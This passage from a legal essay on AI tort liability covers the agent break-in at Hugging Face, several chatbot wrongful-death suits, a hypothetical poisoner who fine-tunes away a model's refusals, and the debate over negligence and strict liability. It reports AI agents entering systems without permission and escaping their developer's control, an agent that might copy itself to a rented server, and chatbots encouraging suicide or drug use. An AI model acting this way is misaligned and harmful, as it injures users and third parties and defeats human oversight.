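Suppose the poisoner used a model whose weights anyone could download, and another programmer had fine-tuned it (trained it further) to remove its refusals. The developer could no longer block the poisoner's account or withdraw the model. The families would argue that releasing the weights was careless, at least if the developer knew how easily people could remove the safeguards. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey advise developers to release potentially dangerous systems in ways that make people less likely to remove the safeguards.

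The developer would have some new defences. It could blame the programmer whose changes made the model dangerous, although this argument weakens if people routinely make such changes. It could argue that the poisoner would otherwise have downloaded a competitor's model, so releasing its own made no difference. Under product liability, it could argue that it is not responsible for someone else's substantial alteration.

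Even if the families win, what the developer owes depends on how state law divides liability. At $10 million a life, the deaths come to $400 million in harm. Suppose the jury assigns 80% of the blame to the poisoner, 15% to the developer and 5% to the programmer, and only the developer has any money. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the developer pays $60 million. Under joint and several liability, the families can collect the whole $400 million from the developer, which could seek reimbursement from the other two but would get nothing.

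These rules vary by state. In negligence cases, California generally makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as lost wages, but liable only for their own share of pain and suffering. The Third Restatement would make a defendant that carelessly failed to guard against a particular intentional wrong pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own, which comes to $380 million in the example.

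The victim can also be partly at fault. If a jury found Hugging Face 20% responsible because of its own security flaws, a California court would reduce its damages by 20%. The barge owner in *Carroll Towing* lost part of its claim for a similar reason.

### The lawsuits after the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face has chosen not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and a full record of the models' activity, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Others have sued, but none of them owned the Hugging Face computers that the agents broke into.

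| Plaintiff | Main complaint | Request to the court |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | Illegal computer access and unfair competition under California law | Bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and change its development practices |
| Florida's attorney general | Reckless and unsafe products, with false claims about their safety | Stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party |
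| California's attorney general | Public nuisance and unfair competition | Order changes, impose civil penalties and make OpenAI give up related profits |

LASST sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. It argues that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct, according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The computer-access statute in the case is the California Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). That act gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computer or data. LASST's unfair competition claim may therefore matter more, because it lets a plaintiff sue over other unlawful business practices.

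To bring that claim, LASST has to show that it lost money or property. It alleges that it diverted resources from its normal work so that it could educate regulators and the public about the attack. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. LASST still has to connect its spending to its existing mission and show that the spending wasn't simply preparation for a lawsuit. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

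California's suit, filed on 16 November, avoids many of the difficulties Hugging Face would face. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as safety, and the state can ask a court to stop it without proving how much any one victim lost. Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. A California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing its dangers, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioid marketing in 2021.

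The state is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. It says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, though these were not all successful attacks. The maximum penalty per defendant would be $200,000 if a court counted 80 violations, or $44 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models could matter more than either amount.

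OpenAI replies that California's suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That is partly an argument about custom, and *The T.J. Hooper* held that following industry custom does not rule out negligence. No court had tested California's allegations when the state sued, and the cases may not produce a ruling on liability. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey expect the cost and uncertainty of a plausible tort suit to push developers towards settlement, which would leave the next plaintiff without a precedent.

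On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems (Lopez 2026, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*). Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, notes that such laws depend on tracing an agent to its owner. An agent that copied itself to a rented server and paid its own bills might leave a victim with nobody to sue, though no one has yet documented such a case.

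## Chatbot death suits as the first tests in court

No court has ruled on liability for a large AI accident, but judges have begun to hear suits from families who say that a chatbot led someone to suicide or murder. These suits raise several questions that a large accident would also raise, such as whether a chatbot is a product, but courts have so far answered few of them. A federal trial judge in Florida issued the most important ruling in May 2025, early in a case that the companies later settled. None of the suits seems to have reached a jury verdict by the start of December 2026.

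### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, used Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. His family says he fell in love with one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. When he confided that he was depressed and thinking about suicide, it told him to "come home" and did not suggest he seek help, according to a summary by the law firm Anderson Kill. He killed himself soon afterwards.

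In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. She also sued Google, where both men had worked before founding the company and which later rehired them. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) begins with the claim that AI developers deliberately give their systems human qualities to blur fiction and reality. She accused the defendants of negligence, deceptive trade practices and selling a defective product.

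The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would give her a legal claim. On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the case go ahead, as Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) describes.

| Issue | Conway's ruling |
|---|---|
| Is the app a product? | Yes, as far as the claims concern its design |
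| Is the chatbot's output protected speech? | Not prepared to say so at this stage |
| Did the companies owe a duty of care? | Yes, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Can Google be liable? | Possibly, as the maker of a component and for aiding Character Technologies |
| Did the companies intentionally inflict emotional distress? | Dismissed, because their conduct was not outrageous enough and was not aimed at the mother |

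*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, explains that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal a ruling like this immediately. FIRE thinks Conway's analysis of the speech question was cursory. No appeals court had reviewed the ruling when the parties settled, and other judges may find its reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the settlement, disclosed in a court filing of 7 January 2026, covered Character Technologies, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

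### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after his death, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT, which he first used for homework, spent several months affirming his feeling that life was meaningless and gave him detailed instructions for suicide (Courthouse News, *'Suicide coach'*, 2025).

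The parents' strongest evidence may be OpenAI's own records. The parents say the company had documented the themes of Adam's conversations and could have stopped the conversations or sent them to a human reviewer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their argument that OpenAI already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

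OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. The company also blamed his "misuse" of the product.

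The case was among the eight that lawyers described when they asked for coordination, according to Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. In a coordinated proceeding, a single judge handles the steps the cases share, such as the exchange of documents and arguments over expert witnesses, but each family keeps its own claim. Coordination saves work but delays trials. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years.

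### The later suits

In July 2026 the San Francisco judge had about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. By 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Most of the early cases concern suicides, but the suits now cover other harms too. The parents of a 19-year-old student say ChatGPT acted as a "drug coach" before his fatal overdose (Daily Journal, *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*, 2026). Another family says ChatGPT planned how their daughter, who had epilepsy, could stop taking her medicine.

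| Group | Suits | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and teenagers, including *Garcia* | 5 | Settled |
| ChatGPT cases coordinated in San Francisco, including *Raine* | 33 | Preparing for trial |
| Tumbler Ridge school shooting, federal court in California | 41 | OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss them |
| Florida State University shooting, federal court in Florida | Several | OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the amended claims |
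| State attorneys general, over chatbot safety | 9 | Early stages |

The list leaves out suits that are neither settled nor coordinated. The first three groups total 79 suits, just over half of which arise from a single shooting in which a user killed other people.

Eight of the nine states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Their main accusation is that the company made unfounded safety claims, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A state making that kind of accusation generally doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused any particular death. The complaints also cite the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa's includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

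### Users who harmed other people

The ninth state is Florida, where Attorney General James Uthmeier opened an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over a shooting a year earlier at Florida State University that killed two people and injured six. In the hours before the shooting, the accused gunman asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and how many victims it usually took to attract media attention, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*. OpenAI says it identified his account after the shooting and gave the information to the police.

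Uthmeier later widened the inquiry to cover possible criminal charges. He sued on 1 June and in September added the request to stop OpenAI from developing new models without approved safeguards (News Service of Florida, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026). One victim's widow has also sued, arguing that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots" or that OpenAI never designed it to recognise such a threat (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). OpenAI says established law doesn't recognise the families' and survivors' claims (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

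On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI's safety system had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026), and the company had closed it in June 2025 without telling the police. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the killings say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it concluded the case did not meet its threshold for contacting them.

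Other suits involve violence between people who knew each other. In August 2025 a Connecticut man killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself. Her estate says ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI asked a federal judge to halt or dismiss a related case because of the suit in state court, but the judge declined in April 2026, Courthouse News reports. In another suit, a North Carolina man says ChatGPT drew up a plan for his wife to poison him. Prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence, but a civil suit requires much less proof.

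In one case, a judge acted before anyone was injured. A California court ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account suspended after his ex-girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it to plan threats. The order was to last about three weeks, until the court could consider a longer one, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

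### The app as a product

Conway applied product liability to "defects in the Character A.I. app rather than ideas or expressions" within it. She pointed to the lack of age checks and reporting tools, and reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

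The distinction long predates the chatbot suits. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the information in the book. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them much as they use a compass. A chatbot that gives advice about drug doses resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts in some ways.

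Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls Conway's line "illusory". He argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that product liability is for physical goods, and that nobody can discuss the defects of such an app without discussing its output. OpenAI makes a similar argument in the Tumbler Ridge cases, describing ChatGPT as a changing online service.

His objection is stronger for the hypothetical railway station poisoning than for *Garcia*. A company can add age checks without changing what its chatbot says. A filter that blocks instructions for making toxins is also a design feature, but its purpose is to change what the chatbot says. The families would call the missing filter a defect in the app, and the developer would reply that they were really suing over information. I expect many judges to side with the families, since the filter works the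 same way whoever wrote the sentence it blocks, but *Garcia* doesn't settle the question.

The ruling on Google could matter more to frontier developers, whose models often run inside other companies' apps. Conway accepted that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer because Garcia alleged that it had "substantially participated" in integrating its models into Character.AI, according to Winston & Strawn. Goldman fears this could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for what others build with it. But the allegations were narrower, describing a model that Google's staff had invented, technology Google had contributed and close cooperation between the companies. A developer that merely sells access to thousands of customers would therefore have a better defence.

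### Output and free speech

The First Amendment limits the damages American courts can award for speech, as well as the speech governments can forbid. Character Technologies argued that users have a right to receive what a chatbot writes. Judge Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but said it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says that the ruling "misses the mark", and Goldman replies that stringing words together is what speech means. He seems right, but that leaves open whether the First Amendment protects this particular speech. Courts have long allowed suits over fraud and defamation, which consist of words. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court also allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after a murderer followed its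 instructions. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. An AI developer would not concede that, so the precedent only partly helps the poisoning victims.

The First Amendment defence should be strongest where the chatbot discussed ideas. One of the San Francisco cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose father blames his death on conversations about philosophy. He told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of happiness) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The defence would be weakest where the AI acted. An AI agent's commands for breaking into a server are also text, but few would argue that the First Amendment protects a human hacker who types them.

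### Proving that the design caused the death

Many courts, with exceptions, have treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's negligence and the death. Raine's parents therefore have to show that ChatGPT contributed to their son's death and that the law should treat that contribution as a cause. OpenAI's evidence that he was already at risk is relevant to the first point but may not help much on the second, because a company that knows some of its users are vulnerable can foresee harm to them.

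OpenAI can present the 100 referrals to help as a safeguard that worked as intended, while the parents can say the referrals show that the system repeatedly detected the danger, yet the conversation continued.

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have to prove a longer chain of events. A call from OpenAI to the police in June 2025 would have helped only if officers had taken it seriously and done something that still mattered eight months later. OpenAI also says that the account's use fell from an average of 30 messages a day to about three from November, and that none of its more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. In the Florida case, any student could have answered the question about when the student union was busiest. The widow's argument is stronger if she relies on the whole conversation, because the questions together were much more alarming than any one of them.

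The plaintiffs do have unusually good records. In most poisoning or shooting cases nobody knows exactly what the killer asked or was thinking, but a chatbot company may hold thousands of timestamped messages. A company might also hold such records in the railway station case if the poisoner had used a hosted model.

### What the company knew

Garcia alleged that the defendants knew of the risks, partly because they had released the app too early, according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026). She cited Google's 2021 decision not to launch the model after employees warned that users might read too much meaning into its text. Conway thought this was enough to infer that Google knew the product was defective. Goldman points out that she could not yet consider how the companies had since responded to the warning. That evidence would have come out in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant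 documents, but because the case settled, the public never saw most of it.

The epilepsy case relies on OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rulebook for how its models should behave. The Model Spec firmly bars models from reproducing copyrighted text but gives less weight to its guidance on medical advice. The family argues that the company therefore "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Raine's parents make the same comparison. Under Hand's formula, the comparison is evidence that the burden of the precaution was low. The same argument would apply easily to a catastrophe if the developer had restricted song lyrics more firmly than information about pathogens.

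The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases have to show that OpenAI had a duty to act because of what it knew. One of them relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that therapists may have to protect people whom their patients threaten. In that case a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. California has since limited the duty to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims, which may be why OpenAI stresses that the messages never mentioned the school.

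Whichever side wins, developers will notice that the company's own monitoring produced the plaintiffs' best evidence. If the company had never scanned its users' conversations, it would have had no flagged account and no employees recommending a call to the police. Ramakrishnan worries about this disincentive to monitor.

The companies also resist making the records public. OpenAI asked the court to keep the shooter's full history sealed to protect the Canadian police investigation. British Columbia's government and the school district, both plaintiffs, objected that this would hide more than 4,000 pages and proposed redacting only the sensitive parts. Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, has asked the judge to unseal the records. Other developers and regulators can learn from a lawsuit only if they can read the evidence.

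### From one death to thousands

Most of the people who died in the San Francisco cases were users. OpenAI can argue that they misused its product and ignored its advice, and Garcia could argue that she would have kept her son off the app if its maker had warned her. Neither argument would apply to strangers poisoned in a railway station, who agreed to nothing and would not have seen a warning on the poisoner's screen. They would not be at fault, but they would have more trouble than users would in showing that the developer owed them a duty.

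The chatbot companies also knew whose accounts were involved. OpenAI could close Van Rootselaar's account and, after the shooting, find the Florida gunman's. When someone runs a downloaded copy of a model, the developer has no account to close or find.

The amounts at stake differ even more. If each of the 79 suits ended in a $10 million award, the total would be $790 million, less than a tenth of the largest insurance policies that Weil describes. Character Technologies and Google could settle five cases and keep operating. Settlements of that size can lead a company to make its product safer for later customers, but they are little evidence of how it would behave if a single accident could cost more than it has.

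The Tumbler Ridge suits most resemble the poisoning, since they involve strangers, a flagged user and a developer that says it owed those strangers no duty. They may not produce an American precedent, because OpenAI has asked for the cases to go to British Columbia. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley was due to hear that request on 17 December 2026.

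## Choosing between negligence and strict liability

Families suing chatbot companies can plead both negligence and strict product liability and see which claim the judge accepts. A legislature writing a rule for frontier AI has to choose one, and so will the first state supreme court to hear a large case. The choice matters most when a careful developer's model does great harm anyway, because the victims then bear the loss unless the developer is strictly liable.

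*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responded to a Lawfare article in which van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung worried that strict liability might hinder innovation. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article replies to Weil's later work, some of it still in manuscript. In Ramakrishnan's reading, considerably more scholars want to replace negligence in AI cases than defend it.

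### The precaution nobody can name

A negligence plaintiff has to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. Suppose a developer skips a round of safety tests and its model then gives someone dangerous advice. The plaintiff must show that the tests would have caught the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Nobody can reliably trace a bad answer through a model's weights, so Weil expects many plaintiffs to fail to prove this even when the developer was plainly careless.

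After some accidents, a court may be unable to point to any reasonable precaution that the developer omitted. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that AI models can fail through "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent".

Weil sees a similar gap in how negligence treats the decision to release a model. He expects courts not to examine that decision, just as they don't examine a driver's choice of an SUV. Economists distinguish how carefully people do something from how much of it they do, and negligence mostly governs the first. Strict liability would give a developer a reason to consider whether to release the model at all, because it would pay for any harm that followed.

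Strict liability also rewards safety research that the law doesn't yet require. Suppose a developer takes every established precaution and its models still cause $40 million of expected harm a year. For $5 million it could fund research with an even chance of halving that harm, which would prevent $10 million of harm a year on average. A strictly liable developer would pay that much less in damages, so it would fund the research. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing for the harm, so the research saves it nothing. Weil notes that his opponents concede this advantage of strict liability. A court could still find a developer negligent for failing to pursue an obvious line of research, but the plaintiff would have to prove what the research would have found.

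Weil also thinks courts would find strict liability easier to apply, since nobody would have to decide how much testing or monitoring a reasonable developer would have done. In the trial over the railway station poisoning, the families would no longer need an expert on filters, but they would still have to prove that the poisoner would have failed without the model.

### Whether negligence is so limited

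Ramakrishnan thinks this account underrates negligence. In his view, a developer may be careless simply in releasing a model despite a substantial risk it can't remove. He cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. She lost because the risk was so small, but Lord Reid added that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

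These precedents would work well against a model with few benefits. They help less with a model that is useful to millions but dangerous in the hands of a few, because nobody could say it is too harmful for every user. Judges can also decide, on policy grounds, that a manufacturer has no duty to keep a lawful product off the market.

Ramakrishnan argues that juries won't draw the economists' distinction between levels of care and levels of activity. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide whether the defendant acted as a reasonably careful person would, with no mention of activity levels. He also found no case in which an AI developer had pleaded that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers plead instead that they took reasonable precautions. He thinks a plea that the danger was unavoidable would invite punitive damages, since a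 company that released a model knowing it could not control the danger looks reckless. The early cases are a limited guide, though, because most concern chatbots whose makers had obvious safeguards available. A developer whose model did something that testing gave no sign of would have more reason to try that defence.

Courts have also made causation easier to prove. When a company fails to warn customers of a danger, many courts presume that the injured customer would have heeded a proper warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The federal appeals court held that if an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the act caused it. By the same reasoning, a court could infer that a developer's failure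 to test for a danger caused the injury that the test was meant to prevent.

Ramakrishnan adds that judges tend to be more lenient about causation when the defendant was clearly careless. A strict liability trial might leave out the evidence of carelessness, and he speculates that judges would then dismiss more cases for weak proof that the model was involved. Such trials might also reveal less about how AI companies work, because a plaintiff who doesn't have to prove fault has less need to search a company's files for ignored warnings. The prospect of punitive damages would still give her a reason to look.

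The two rules also affect the choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights. After a cyberattack, victims will find it hard to show that the attacker used a particular downloaded model, whereas a company that hosts its model may have logs. Under either rule, a developer therefore has some reason to prefer publishing the weights. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a court can hold the riskier choice against the developer, but strict liability does not offset the incentive in this way.

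### Models with too many uses to foresee

Ramakrishnan gives what he calls a "qualified defense" of negligence, and much of his argument depends on how general AI models are. A developer whose model writes software, tutors children and discusses grief has to foresee far more ways it could contribute to an injury than the maker of a medical scanner does.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would accept strict liability for every misuse and modification of an AI model. The original developer would have to pay if a novice learned programming from the model and later used those skills to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, or if a university carelessly fine-tuned the model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient was harmed by a wrong diagnosis. Courts have refused to impose strict product liability on makers of sound components that other companies build into defective products, partly because the makers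 could hardly insure against every unknown hazard in someone else's product.

These examples count against a strict liability rule covering all misuse. Weil relies on the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which a court or legislature could limit to the most dangerous capabilities. Negligence would then still have to govern the many other injuries that AI models cause.

Negligence is also flexible enough to help victims when no one has sold anything. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that those who keep anthrax must take care to stop others from stealing it and killing people with it. Ramakrishnan would extend this reasoning to a developer that guards its model weights badly. Product liability would not help the victims of a stolen model, because it covers only products that a company has sold or distributed.

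Other scholars defend negligence or something close to it. According to Ramakrishnan's survey, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin also value its flexibility, while Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi would hold AI developers to a professional standard like the one for doctors. A professional standard usually depends heavily on what competent practitioners already do, so Weil's point about research seems to apply to it especially strongly. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey would divide AI harms among several rules, with negligence covering only some of them.

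### Benefits the developer cannot collect

Suppose that, even with reasonable care, releasing a model would earn its developer $100 million and cause $300 million of expected harm to others, perhaps through a 3% chance of a $10 billion accident. Society would lose $200 million on average. If courts judge only the developer's safeguards, negligence allows the release, because a careful company pays nothing. Strict liability stops it, because the company would expect to pay three times its profit. The strongest objection to strict liability concerns benefits to people who never pay the developer, which this example leaves out.

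The release might also create $400 million of public benefit that the developer can't charge for, for example if defenders use the model to repair software that everyone relies on. Society would then be $200 million better off with the release, but strict liability would still stop it because the developer's own profit and expected liability would be unchanged.

| Rule | No public benefit (society loses $200 million) | $400 million public benefit (society gains $200 million) |
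|---|---|---|
| Negligence, judging only the safeguards | Release | Release |
| Negligence, judging the release as well | No release | Release |
| Strict liability | No release | No release |
| Strict liability, with a subsidy equal to the public benefit | No release | Release |

The second row is roughly Ramakrishnan's position and the fourth is Weil's. Both rules give the right answer in both columns if the figures are accurate. In the right-hand column, however, Ramakrishnan's rule leaves the victims to bear the $300 million of expected harm while the public enjoys the benefit. Under Weil's rule, the developer compensates the victims and taxpayers pay for the benefit. Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside fairness between the victim and the developer, partly because he thinks the total harm and benefit may matter far more when the risk is as large as a biological catastrophe.

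English judges were already arguing about cases like those in the left-hand column in 1880, when the court in *Powell v. Fall* said that if the profit from a dangerous machine will not pay for the damage it does, the machine harms the public and the law ought to suppress it. That reasoning omits the benefits to others shown in the right-hand column. Ramakrishnan gives the example of vaccines, which also protect people who have not received them. Lawsuits probably drove some vaccines off the market or held back production.

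Weil replies that governments should pay for public benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, on which Congress already spends billions. Excusing developers from paying for harm is also a subsidy, but he considers it badly targeted because its value to a company depends on how much harm the company does to others, which may have little to do with how much good it does.

Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature will create a suitable subsidy soon, and argues that a general one would not solve the problem. Suppose a model feature, such as help with analysing code, would earn the developer $5 million, cause $20 million of expected harm and bring the public $60 million of benefit. Under strict liability, a developer that receives its grant whether or not it offers the feature is still $15 million better off leaving it out. Only a payment tied to that feature would change its decision,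 and an agency would have to set such payments for a great many features. Similarly, a strictly liable developer might train its model to avoid questions about medicine doses, although most people who ask want to take the medicine safely.

This is a good answer to a general subsidy, but negligence also requires someone to make the same estimates. After an accident, a jury would have to compare the feature's benefits with its risks. The injured person would be in the courtroom, but the people the feature helped would be absent. Ramakrishnan accepts that mistakes and legal costs could make developers too cautious under negligence as well. He wants judges to dismiss more weak claims early, but that would probably also end some good claims before the plaintiffs had seen the company's files.

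### Rules in between

A court or legislature could keep negligence but make the developer prove that it was careful. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would let a case reach the jury based on the model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan also considers a stronger version, under which the jury would have to find for the plaintiff unless the developer showed that it had probably taken reasonable care. William Powers, a torts scholar, suggested a similar presumption for manufacturing defects in 1991. In a suit over the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would have to explain why its containment failed.

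Much would depend on what counts as a malfunction. Besides acts that resemble crimes and clear breaches of safety expectations, Ramakrishnan suggests counting behaviour that goes against the developer's specific intentions, or against intentions that a careful developer would have had. A model that helped the poisoner after he got past its safeguards might meet this test, because its developer had meant it to refuse. So might a model whose developer had never tried to make it refuse, if a careful developer would have tried. Reversing the burden of proof would still leave careful developers free of liability, so it wouldn't give them Weil's incentive to look for new safety methods.

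Another compromise is strict liability for a defined set of harms or capabilities, with negligence for everything else. Strict liability would then cover help with making a pathogen but not the programming tutor. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw the line well. A model that attacks a power grid on its own seems clearly dangerous, but he asks how a court should classify one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. These capabilities differ mainly in how much risk they create, so drawing the line would require much the same judgment as negligence. He also expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers. Withholding one more hacking model would then protect few people, and releasing it might help defenders.

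A legislature could avoid some of this difficulty by defining the harm instead, for instance as mass deaths from a pathogen that someone made with a model's help. The public would lose little from such a rule if few legitimate users need that help. But the rule would cover the accidents most likely to bankrupt a developer, for which strict liability gives the developer the least reason to take care. Ramakrishnan is more open to strict liability for obvious malfunctions, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's suicide, because those usually indicate carelessness anyway. In 2016, Matthew Scherer proposed a different boundary, under which strict liability would ordinarily apply to AI systems that a specialist agency had not certified as safe.

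A third possibility is to treat the AI's act as if a human employee had done it, and make the developer pay whenever a person would have been liable. This works fairly well for deliberate wrongs. If a model steals passwords, a court can compare it with a human thief without settling whether the model is conscious.

Careless acts are much harder to judge. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If it made up the answer, a court might compare it to a careless adviser. But if it took the answer from a faulty database supplied by its developer, the chatbot may have behaved reasonably, and a rule that considers only its conduct would excuse the developer. Ramakrishnan gives a similar example from medicine. If most doctors rely on the same model for a diagnosis, its error rate becomes the professional norm, and a court comparing the model with competent doctors could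 never find it negligent.

The rule could also lead developers to choose less effective safety measures. A developer might train its model to refuse suspicious requests, or it might check users' identities before giving them access to a dangerous capability. If liability depends on how reasonably the model behaved, the developer has a reason to prefer training even when identity checks would prevent more harm.

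Ramakrishnan's proposal to widen developers' duty of care also uses the comparison with human wrongs, but it keeps the negligence standard. He cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed fraud victims to sue an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee it had reason to distrust. An AI developer has a closer connection to its agent than the bank had to its employee, because the developer made the agent. Under his proposal, the victim of a fraudulent AI agent could sue for lost money, but would need evidence that the developer was careless unless the court also adopted the malfunction rule.

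### What separates the two sides

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree partly about who should estimate the harm and public benefit of AI. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to estimate the harm and relies on a government to estimate the public benefit. Negligence leaves both estimates to a jury. Weil doubts that courts can judge technical care well, and Ramakrishnan doubts that governments will pay for the right benefits. Punitive damages weaken Weil's position, because he would ask juries to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil calls this a formidable challenge but points out that regulators would face it too, with less information, because they would have to act before anything had gone wrong.

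Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how developers would respond to paying for every injury. Weil expects them to find ways of making the same services safer, while Ramakrishnan expects many to make their models refuse more requests and to leave out useful features. Weil says exempting developers from this liability makes sense only if the liability would reduce public benefits by more than it reduces harm, and if there is no better way to reward those benefits.

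The better liability rule probably depends on the capability. A developer can refuse to help design a pathogen without turning away many legitimate users, but refusing to look for software flaws would also turn away the people who repair them, because they ask much the same questions as attackers.

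## Using punitive damages to charge for catastrophes that did not happen

Strict liability makes even a careful developer pay for accidents it can afford, but does much less to deter accidents that would bankrupt it. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the first version of his forthcoming *Oregon Law Review* paper, proposes charging developers for such disasters in advance. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, the developer would pay compensation for that harm and punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked.

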